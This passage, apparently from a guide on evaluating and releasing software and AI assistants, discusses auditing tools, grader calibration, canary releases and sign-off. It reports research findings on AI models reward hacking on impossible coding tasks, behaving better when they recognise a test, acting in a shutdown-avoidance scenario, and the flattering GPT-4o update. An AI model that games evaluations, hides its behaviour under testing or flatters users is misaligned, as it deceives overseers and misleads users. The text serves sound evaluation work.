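The choice of auditor model still affects what a test finds. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more cheerful during a conversation, then tested whether Bloom could tell it from the normal version. The two versions' average scores differed by about six points with most auditor models but by one point with GPT-5, so a team using only GPT-5 as the auditor would have nearly missed the behavior.

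None of this evidence compares people and tools on the same product for the same number of hours. Microsoft's and OpenAI's accounts also predate today's models, which have probably narrowed the gap in specialist knowledge and variety. CSET's objection that an automation framework can't decide which failures to test for is likely to remain valid for longer. A current model can suggest a good list, but the company still has to choose the standards its assistant must meet.

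The two methods work best in sequence. The file service could have three people from support and billing use the assistant for a day, then turn every new kind of problem into a seed. That takes about 24 person-hours once, and the service can run the seeds on every later version.

### What a low failure rate describes

Suppose the company runs 200 refund conversations and finds four promises, a failure rate of 2%:

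| Situation | Conversations | Promises | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer asks about the policy | 180 | 0 | 0% |
| The customer says support has already agreed | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The 2% depends on how many seeds of each kind somebody wrote. The rate in real use is

*F* = *p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + …

where *p* is the share of real conversations in each situation and *f* is the failure rate there. If 1% of real billing conversations are of the second kind, *F* is 0.2%. After a billing error, half of them might be, and *F* would be 10%. The assistant hasn't changed, but the mix of customers has. Anthropic makes the same point about Petri, whose absolute scores depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of seeds.

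A test that finds no failures has the same weakness. If 200 conversations were a random sample of real ones and none failed, the true failure rate would probably be below about 1.5%, which still allows up to 150 promises in 10,000 conversations. Invented scenarios are not a random sample, so even that limit doesn't apply to them.

Small changes in the set-up can also change the score a lot. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Giving the auditor records of the target's behavior on a related benchmark raised one average score from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Most of that increase appeared even when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract. Giving the auditor a real code base to use lowered another average score from 4.8 to 1.3. They found no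 consistent effect for two other behaviors, with 20 conversations in most conditions.

Safeguards on the auditor model also blocked some tests of harmful requests, so the researchers had to leave those results out. When a test is blocked, a team should record the behavior as untested, not as a pass.

These results are a good reason to run a small pilot with two auditors and two wordings of each seed. If the failure rate is 2% in one version and 15% in another, the company should report both. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends comparing runs instead of relying on absolute scores. The runs need the same scoring rules, and the comparison should exclude conversations in which the auditor itself failed.

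### Targets that recognise a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would with a customer. It can detect this from flaws in the simulation, such as tools that return inconsistent results, or from the task itself, because few real users give a model unsupervised access to secret documents and a reason to leak them.

Better simulation helps with the first kind. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was the test. A test that the model couldn't tell from real use would pass as real 50% of the time. Ordinary Petri tests of reward hacking passed 4.6% of the time, and tests that gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to use passed 32.8% of the time. The target, Claude Sonnet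 4.5, cheated about as often with these resources as without them.

The second kind is harder to remove. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, adding the same resources left the pass rate near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

Other methods bring tests closer to real use:

- The auditor can revise each message after criticism. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that this raised the pass rate from 10% to 26% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target.
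- The target can run inside the software that customers use. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* does this for coding agents, though the auditor still simulates most of what their tools return.
- The test can continue a real conversation, as in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), which starts from public coding sessions.

More realism can also weaken a test. When Anthropic made Petri's seeds subtler, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Judging by the transcripts, some models seem to have missed the opportunity to misbehave, so the lower scores were not necessarily a sign of better behavior.

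It is unclear how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, with only modest effects on what it did. The evidence was stronger by November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and 32% for Claude Opus 5, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. cheema criticizes Anthropic for not reporting whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much.

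peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly by adding a sentence to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

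An effect of that size would matter a lot to the file service. If the assistant recognised 80% of the refund tests and never made a promise in those, a measured failure rate of 2% would mean a rate of 10% with customers it believes are real. The company can't make this correction because it doesn't know how many tests the assistant recognised, but it can repeat peralice's experiment by running the refund seeds with and without a sentence announcing a test. If the announcement lowers the failure rate, the rate without it is probably too low as well, since the assistant will have recognised some of those tests unprompted. An unchanged rate would be only mildly reassuring, because the assistant may have recognised the tests both times.

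## Automated red-teaming: checking the model graders

A measured failure rate also depends on the grader that counts the failures. If the file service's grader marks "customers usually get their money back" as harmless, the measured count of promised refunds can be zero even though the assistant promised dozens. Nobody has time to read every conversation, so people check the grader on a sample before they rely on it for the rest.

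### Calibrating a grader

For refund promises, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Write a rubric, which is the rule the grader applies, with examples from both sides of the line. For instance, "I can't promise anything, but the money will arrive by Friday" counts as a promise.
2. Collect about 200 conversations, including plenty of failures, and set half of them aside. Don't use the grader's verdicts to choose them, because a sample of flagged conversations can't reveal what the grader misses.
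3. Have three people label each conversation separately, without seeing the grader's verdict.
4. Measure how often the people agree. Discuss the cases that split them and add the outcomes to the rubric.
5. Run the grader on the first half, compare its verdicts with the majority's, and revise its instructions.
6. Test the revised grader on the half set aside.
7. Repeat the comparison whenever the assistant, the attacker model, the grader or the rubric changes.

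At ten minutes per conversation, the labelling takes 100 hours. The team should also run the grader twice on the same conversations and count the verdicts that change. Many testers set a grader's temperature, which controls its randomness, to zero, but Tamba argues in *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) that this alone doesn't make verdicts reproducible.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a grader for a test of how chatbots handle risks to children. Thirty parents labelled replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and a clinical psychologist labelled the replies about mental health. When a second parent relabelled the replies to 30 prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time, with a κ (the chance-corrected score used earlier for bug reports) of 0.525. The grader combined scores from three models, with weights and a cut-off chosen to match the human labels.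 On a held-out set of parents' labels, it reached a κ of 0.55, so it agreed with parents about as well as they agreed with each other.

They also graded an imaginary chatbot that refuses every request, and the grader accepted 99.9% of its replies. This showed that the grader wasn't just reacting to alarming questions. The file service could run the same check with an assistant that answers everything with "Please contact support".

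### How far people agree about harm

In early red-teaming, people showed little agreement about how well attacks had worked. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated how far the attacker had got the model to "say something bad". Agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on a version of κ for several raters. Reducing the five-point scale to yes or no raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attackers' ratings raised it to 0.55. Ganguli and colleagues had deliberately let participants decide what counted as harmful, and only a chemist or a weapons expert could judge some of the replies.

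Some later studies found much better agreement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), two evaluators answered several narrower questions about each reply. They always agreed on whether the model had refused. On whether the reply was harmful, κ ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 depending on the model and language. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people reached 0.799 overall on a similar score, with 0.818 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. Chance-corrected scores can fall when nearly all replies deserve the same label, so Claude's replies were not necessarily harder to judge.

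These studies used different replies and raters, so they don't prove that narrower questions caused the improvement. It is still sensible to ask "Did the assistant say that the customer would get a refund?" before asking "Did the assistant mislead the customer?" People will probably agree more often on the first question, but it misses replies that mislead the customer without promising a refund, so the rubric may need both.

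### How well graders match people

The overall share of matching verdicts can make a useless grader look good. If 1% of conversations contain a promise, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 99% of the time. A team should instead measure two figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that the grader passes.

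The grader that never flags anything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

Several recent studies found good agreement between graders and people. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested safety in three Indian languages and gave native speakers the same guidelines as the grader. κ for safe-or-unsafe verdicts was between 0.81 and 0.84. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two model graders with three people on 80 samples. When scoring models' written reasoning out of five, a grader and a person gave the same score 84.7% of the time, and two people did so 80.9% of the time. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports κ of 0.72 and 0.82 for two models, with 25 cases each. Samples this small can show that a grader broadly follows the rubric, but they may contain too few failures to measure how many it misses.

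*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automatic graders did much worse on replies to deliberate attacks. The researchers used five attack methods on four open models, ran an automatic grader on the replies, and had people label 6,642 that it had flagged as harmful. People agreed that only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. The researchers then tested four other graders on a balanced set of 2,746 replies, where guessing would score 50%. One grader got 45% right on one model's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% on another's. Accuracy also varied with the attack and the subject.

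The low scores partly reflect the choice of replies. One grader had already flagged all of them as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the sample left out easy refusals, and the study can't measure how many harmful replies graders miss. The four graders were also specialised safety classifiers, so their scores are weaker evidence about how well today's strongest models would grade. But a red-teaming report counts flagged replies, so false flags directly distort its results. In one comparison, the attack that appeared most successful came last after the researchers corrected for false flags. That attack sent many altered copies of a request and kept the reply that a grader scored as most harmful.

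Suppose the assistant never promises a refund, but the grader wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations. If the company counts a seed as a failure when the grader flags any of 100 attempts, and the errors are independent, the seed has an 87% chance of being counted as a failure. People should therefore read the flagged attempts before reporting that an attack works.

Changes in style can affect a grader too. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful ones a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that no grader it tested was reliable throughout, and that minor formatting changes and paraphrases could make graders less reliable. A team can test for this with little effort by rewriting 50 labelled replies in a different tone without changing their meaning,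 then counting the verdicts that change.

The subject being graded also matters. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six model graders on violent requests and on advice in regulated fields such as finance. The graders were more consistent about violence. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the others were more lenient. The study didn't compare the graders with people, so it doesn't show which of them was right. Refund promises are closer to financial advice than to violence, so a good score on a general safety benchmark is weak evidence that a grader can judge them.

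### From flagged conversations to a true failure rate

A grader flags real failures and some acceptable conversations:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. Suppose the file service runs 10,000 conversations and its grader flags 300, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. The true rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.14%. The conversations then divide roughly as follows, with small differences from rounding:

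| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 102 | 11 | 114 |
| Acceptable | 198 | 9,689 | 9,886 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Two-thirds of the flags are false, even though the grader is right about 98% of acceptable conversations, because there are so many acceptable ones.

The corrected rate is less precise than it looks. Suppose the company had estimated the grader's accuracy from 100 real failures and 1,000 acceptable conversations. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to about 2.1% for the true rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, because at a specificity of 0.97, false alarms alone could account for all 300 flags. Running ten times as many conversations would narrow the interval by only about 6%.

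For failures this rare, people could do better without the grader. Labelling 1,100 randomly chosen conversations would give an interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbots, where none of seven graders was accurate enough to do better than the same number of human labels used alone. They expect stronger graders to be accurate enough, and one already was on an easier benchmark.

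The grader is more useful here for choosing what people should read. Reading all 300 flagged conversations takes 50 hours, versus 183 hours for the 1,100 random ones. If people confirm 102 failures, dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 again gives about 114. The range is now roughly 0.9% to 1.4%, because the specificity no longer matters.

The company still needs about 100 known failures to measure sensitivity. In the earlier example, the assistant promised a refund in a fifth of the conversations where the customer said support had already agreed. At that rate, about 500 such conversations should contain 100 promises, and reading all 500 would take 83 hours. Some of the failures should come from other seeds, since a grader may catch this kind of promise and miss others.

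Finding the 11 unflagged failures is much harder. A reader sampling unflagged conversations would find roughly one failure in every 850, which takes about 140 hours of reading. As with findings that a filter discards, the reader will find failures faster by looking where the grader is most likely to be wrong, such as just below its cut-off. But the share of failures there is a poor guide to the share among the other unflagged conversations.

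The correction can also mislead when the company changes the assistant. Suppose a new version fails just as often, but its wordier replies reduce the grader's specificity from 0.98 to 0.97. The grader would flag about 399 conversations instead of 300, and the old correction would give a failure rate of 2.26%, almost double the true rate.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors like this with exam questions and recommends checking J, the denominator of the correction formula, separately for each model tested. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one grader's J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same correction for both models could make the better one appear clearly worse. The file service should therefore label some of the new version's conversations before comparing it with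 the old one.

### Graders related to the attacker or the target

A grader from the same model family as its target may be too lenient. UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial* lists favouring the same family among graders' known biases, and recommends assessing a grader on the specific task. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes models' preference for their own text as real but small and uneven, and cites one study in which graders rated other models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher.

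A detailed rubric doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most graders scored related models too generously, although two Llama graders were harsher on related models in a health test. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a model from the same company second of nine, while two other graders ranked it fourth. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was bias or a reasonable difference in judgment. Human labels would help settle such questions.

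One remedy, used in *CoEval* (2026), is to exclude any grader made by the same company as the model under test. This prevents graders from favouring their own company's models, but graders from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten graders. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, ten such verdicts carry about as much information as three or four independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between graders from different companies as between graders from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models. Choosing another company's grader is therefore worthwhile, but a unanimous panel can still be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request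 on which its graders nearly always agreed and were often wrong.

Errors that the attacker and the grader share can be harder to notice. Suppose neither model classifies "customers usually get their money back" as a promise. The attacker won't steer the assistant towards saying it, and the grader won't flag it if the assistant does. Calibration may not reveal the gap either, because a labelled sample drawn only from the attacker's conversations might contain no such reply. The sample should also include conversations from human testers and, where customers' privacy allows, real support chats.

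### Which human work grows

Suppose the file service increases its refund tests from 10,000 conversations to 100,000:

| Human work | What makes it grow | Effect of ten times the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rubric | New harms and policy changes | None |
| Labelling a sample | New harms, languages and targets | None |
| Settling disputed cases | New kinds of borderline reply | Some, as rarer cases appear |
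| Reading every flagged conversation | More runs | 500 hours instead of 50 |
| Finding every missed failure | More runs | 114 to find instead of 11 |
| Deciding whether the rate is acceptable | More releases | None |

The company can avoid most of the extra reading if it only wants to know the failure rate. Reading a random 300 of the 3,000 flagged conversations would still take 50 hours and would give a good estimate of how many flags are real. But somebody has to read every flagged conversation if a single failure could be serious, such as the assistant revealing another customer's files.

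Adding a new harm or a new model takes work that adding more runs doesn't. Each new harm needs a rubric and labels, so ten new harms at 100 hours each would take 1,000 hours of labelling. A new target needs fresh conversations, because its replies may lead the grader to make new kinds of mistakes. A new grader takes much less work, since the team can run it on conversations that people have already labelled and read only those where its grades differ from the human labels.

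Someone needs the authority to settle disputed cases. If two labellers think "you should be fine" is a promise and the third doesn't, a vote gives the grader a label to match, but the company still has to decide what it wants its assistant to say. Recording that decision in the rubric saves people from arguing about the same phrase in the next run.

The company needs more than an accurate failure rate to decide what to do. If the assistant handles 5,000 billing conversations a month and the tests resemble them, a rate of 1.14% means about 57 false promises a month. The company could honour those promises, send all refund questions to staff, or delay the release. The choice depends partly on how much harm a false promise does to a customer like Marta, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

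## Staged deployment: choosing metrics, stages and stopping rules

Even a perfect grader only counts failures in conversations that the file service's team has set up. To find out how a new version behaves with real customers, the company has to release it, and releasing it to a few customers first limits the damage. Staged deployment needs less advance specification than the other checks because the new version is judged against the old one, so nobody has to define a correct download. People choose a few measurements, such as the share of downloads that fail, and decide how much worse the new version may do on each.

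### The stages of a release

Suppose customers make 100,000 downloads a day and one in 1,000 normally fails, mostly because of dropped connections. A release could go as follows:

1. The team writes down the metrics, the limits, the length of each stage and who may stop the release.
2. Staff use the new version with their own accounts for two days.
3. A tool gives the new version to 1% of customers for three hours, including a busy time of day, since some faults appear only under heavy load.
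4. If every metric stays within its limit, the tool widens the release to 10% of customers for a day, then to 50% for three days, then to everyone.
5. If a metric crosses its limit, the tool returns everyone to the old version, and people look for the cause afterwards.

The stages differ in the size of the fault they can reveal:

| Stage | Downloads | Normal failures | Failures if the rate doubles | Failures if a fifth of downloads break |
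|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for three hours | 125 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25 |
| 10% for a day | 10,000 | 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 50% for three days | 150,000 | 150 | 300 | 30,000 |

The three-hour canary would expose a badly broken version but not a doubled failure rate. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* likewise recommends using the canary to look for catastrophic failures and leaving subtler comparisons to the larger stages.

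The team also has to measure the two versions separately. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, which adds only one percentage point to the failure rate of the whole service. Anyone watching only the overall rate could mistake that increase for normal variation.

Google also describes testing a new version on real traffic without showing customers its replies. A tool copies customers' requests to the new version, then discards its replies or compares them with the old version's. The comparison is differential testing with real inputs. The method would suit the file service's downloads and searches, but copied deletions could destroy real files if the two versions share storage.

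Rolling back restores the old program but not the data, such as files the new version deleted by mistake. The old version may also be unable to read files the new one has written, so the team should rehearse a rollback on staff accounts first.

### Automated canary analysis

Spinnaker, an open-source release tool, can compare the two versions automatically. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* explains the default method, and Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting values:

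1. The operator starts two groups of machines at the same time, with the same size and traffic. The canary runs the new version and the baseline runs the old one. Machines that have been running for days would make a poor baseline, because their caches are already full.
2. The tool collects readings of each metric from both groups. It needs at least 50 per metric in each run, and three runs of an hour each are a reasonable start.
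3. A statistical test estimates the difference between the groups for each metric, with a 98% confidence interval. The metric fails only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band and the change exceeds a limit that people have set.
4. The score is the percentage of metrics that pass, with weights if people have sorted the metrics into groups.
5. A score below 75 stops the release immediately. The last run must score at least 95.

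Careless settings can let a bad release pass this procedure. If the team puts 20 metrics in one group and one fails, the score is 95 and the release passes, even if the failing metric counts lost files. If the team marks that metric as critical, a bad enough failure reduces the score to zero. Noise can also hide a real change. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23% against a limit of 20%, but the readings vary so much that the canary passes. By default, a metric with no data doesn't count towards the score, so a canary that has stopped reporting failures may appear healthy. The team should therefore require data for every important metric.

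Choosing metrics takes the most judgment. Google recommends ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. If each metric raises a false alarm in 1% of canaries, independently of the others, 12 metrics will stop about 11% of good releases and 100 metrics will stop 63%. Even a sensible metric can mislead. For example, "file not found" errors rise when the service loses files, but also when somebody shares a broken link. The team could leave these errors out of the comparison and instead have a program regularly download a file known to exist.

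People also have to recognize when a flagged change was intended. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It would flag a new version that took twice as long to answer but gave much better answers, and someone then had to explain that the slowdown was intended.

Some Google engineers ignored a failed canary and pushed a broken release. The canary system also learned each service's usual behavior, so a team that kept retrying a dangerous release could eventually train it to treat the fault as normal. An agent that automatically retries failed releases could do the same with nobody watching. The file service should let the tool or anyone on duty stop a release, but only a named person should be able to override a stop, and they should have to give a written reason.

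Operators think canaries are worth this trouble, though their evidence is rough. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the system probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they found its effect very hard to measure. Waze, the navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, say that their company, CloudKitchens, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They expect companies to need such checks more as AI writes more of the code.

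### The rule of three

A release can pass every stage without a single failure and still contain rare faults. Suppose each use fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one that would give such a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication use this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30.

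After Abenhaïm's refactoring, the program ran for roughly 30 sessions without an observed bug. By the rule of three, up to 10% of sessions could still fail. Abenhaïm acknowledges that no amount of use can prove that a program has no hidden defects.

The file service would need three million downloads without a failure to show that fewer than one in a million fails. That would take 30 days with every customer on the new version, but more than eight years with a 1% canary. Only a full release can supply this evidence in a reasonable time, so customers have to be exposed to the risk before the company has finished measuring it.

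The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and typical, and that somebody would notice a failure. A thousand downloads of the same file by one customer are not a thousand independent trials. If nobody compares the downloaded files with the originals, three million downloads without a complaint could still include corrupted files.

Frequent changes make the evidence much weaker. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be another long run without failures. If agents change the download code every day, each version handles only 100,000 downloads. Even if none of them fails, that version could still have a failure rate of one in 33,000 under the rule.

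### Reliability that testing can't show

Some software needs failure rates so low that no test could run long enough to measure them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

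Fixing faults along the way doesn't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini report that when a command and control system was tested, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

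Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a clean run implies about the future. For an observer with no other information, a program that has run for time *t*₀ without failing has this chance of surviving a further time *t*:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so thirty clean sessions would give even odds that the next thirty are clean too. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for Abenhaïm's program, which had already gone through 31 rounds of auditing. But justifying much better odds requires evidence other than the thirty sessions.

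A good track record adds less assurance than people might expect. By the same reasoning, a development process that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* has an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of succeeding again. After nine good releases, that is 10/11, or about 91%. The calculation also assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if the company has just switched to a different coding model.

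These arguments don't set one limit for all software. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, and note that faster computers allow far more simulated testing. The main doubt is then whether the test oracle is right. Butler and Finelli likewise calculate that a system receiving one input a day could meet their target after 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Running many fast tests before release is therefore better than waiting for customers to find rare faults, provided the tests can recognize a wrong result.

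### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad release can also pass because nobody measured what was wrong with it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an updated version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests of the new model generally looked good before launch. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy and were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the users' positive signals over the testers' unease and launched the model.

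After two days of monitoring, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, 27 April, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI already had a specification that discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The A/B test was also not fully independent of the update's training, which had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model that learned to please people in the moment would score well on both. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admits that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

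The wider stages were also very short. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If OpenAI had kept the rollout to 5% of them for those first few days, roughly 25 million people would have had the new model. Their complaints would probably have been enough to reveal the problem before the other 95% were exposed to it.

OpenAI said it would make several changes:

- It would treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good.
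- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its A/B tests.
- It would sometimes give a new version to volunteers first.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These promises give human judgment more weight, which seems right after this failure. But OpenAI doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, so outsiders can't tell how many good releases such a rule would delay. The file service could check a tester's hunch with a measurement. Four colleagues could each read 50 pairs of replies, with one reply from each version in random order, and mark the one that would serve the customer better. At a minute per pair, this would take less than four hours in total.

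### Bun's Rust version inside Claude Code

Anthropic used Claude Code, its coding agent, as an early deployment stage for Bun's port to Rust. When Sumner merged the new code on 14 May 2026, he was not yet confident enough to release it. From 17 June, new versions of Claude Code ran on the Rust port. Bun's users could opt into a preview, but a month after Claude Code switched, there was still no stable release.

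Sumner reports that Claude Code started about 10% faster on Linux with the port, but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in a personal copy of Claude Code, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices.

This is good evidence that the port could run one large program, but weaker evidence about Bun as a whole, because Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features. For example, the fault that stopped pages from refreshing during web development would probably never appear in Claude Code. The startup figures also compare consecutive versions of Claude Code rather than two groups running at the same time, and Google warns that other things can change between the two periods.

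Using the port in Claude Code first was still sensible, because Anthropic controlled both programs, could measure how they ran, and could ship a fix without waiting for other companies. But a stage with millions of devices is far too large for a first canary, and it exposed Anthropic's customers to any fault that the million assertions had missed.

### Slow and hidden harms

A three-hour canary can't reveal a fault that takes longer than three hours to do damage. For a slow process, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes. The file service's recycle bin keeps deleted files for thirty days, so a bug that destroys them on the twentieth day would reach every customer before anyone noticed. The team should test for such bugs before release, on a copy of the service whose clock it can move forward.

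Other harms don't show up in the metrics. If a new version lets one customer open another's files, downloads still succeed and response times stay normal. Google's calculation of the damage from a canary covers failed requests and explicitly leaves out incidents such as data leaks. A smaller canary may expose fewer files, but it doesn't make the leak easier to detect.

A harmful reply can improve a metric. Marta, the student who asked the assistant for a refund, would probably give a thumbs-up to the false promise that her money will arrive by Friday. She learns the promise was false when her rent is due, and by then she may be complaining to support staff who don't know which version she used. So the company should record the version with each conversation and compare complaints between versions for several weeks after the release.

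### When releases overlap

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Two simultaneous canaries can affect each other's measurements, and they make it harder for people to keep track of the system during an emergency. Teams whose agents produce many changes will struggle to follow this advice.

Suppose the file service's agents make 300 changes a week. The full sequence of stages takes about six days, so if only one release can be in progress at a time, almost all 300 changes have to go out together. If the team drops the wider stages and runs three-hour canaries around the clock, it can fit in 56 releases a week, with five or six changes in each, but it loses the stages that could detect a doubled failure rate.

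If 1% of changes are bad enough to fail a canary, about 5% of these small bundles will fail, or three a week. With 3,000 changes a week, each canary contains about 54 changes, and 42% of canaries will fail, or 23 a week. The team could find the bad change in a failed canary by repeatedly testing half of the suspects, as Carlini's agents did with the Linux kernel, but each search would take about six more canaries. The 23 searches would need around 140 canaries, and a week has room for only 56. The extra canaries would also expose customers to known faults again, so the team should try to reproduce each failure with copied traffic instead.

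Searching by halves also assumes that one change is responsible. In its early assessment of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that several changes may have caused the problem together, though each had looked beneficial alone. These included the new feedback reward, changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Testing each change separately can't find such a fault, and testing every pair of 54 changes would mean checking 1,431 combinations.

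The company can run canaries in parallel for components that share no data or machines, such as the public help pages and the storage code. Changes to the storage code should still go out one at a time, even if the agents have to wait.

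## Signing off a release

Red-team tests may show that the file service's assistant will make about 57 false refund promises a month, but they can't settle whether the company should release it. A named person makes that decision and accepts the remaining risk. If the release goes wrong, that person has to explain what they knew and why they went ahead. Although signing adds no evidence, it gives someone who can block the release a personal reason to check what evidence is missing.

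### The sign-off form

A release form can fit on one page:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Release | Version 84 adds password-reset links and lets the assistant answer billing questions |
| First claim and its evidence | A reset link changes a password at most once. The property tests pass, and they caught all eight seeded faults |
| Second claim and its evidence | The assistant makes false refund promises in under 2% of test conversations. People read all 300 that the grader flagged |
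| Known gaps | Nobody tested a crash during two simultaneous resets. The grader's human labels cover only English |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A customer can open another customer's file, failed downloads double, or refund complaints exceed 15 in a week |
| Who decides | Ingrid Moe, head of product |
| Who may refuse | The security lead or the head of support, each acting alone |

Jarmak advises asking what could prove each claim false. An agent's explanation of why the code is safe doesn't count as evidence unless it leads to a check that somebody can run. If a claim has no such check, the form should name the expert who judged it.

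Before the release, the team should write down what would make them withdraw it, because afterwards the people who approved it have a reason to explain away bad numbers. The list of known gaps should include hunches, such as the unease testers felt before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In an emergency, somebody may have to release without completing the full form, but Jarmak would still have them record who decided, why, what the exception covers, what evidence they had and what must happen next.

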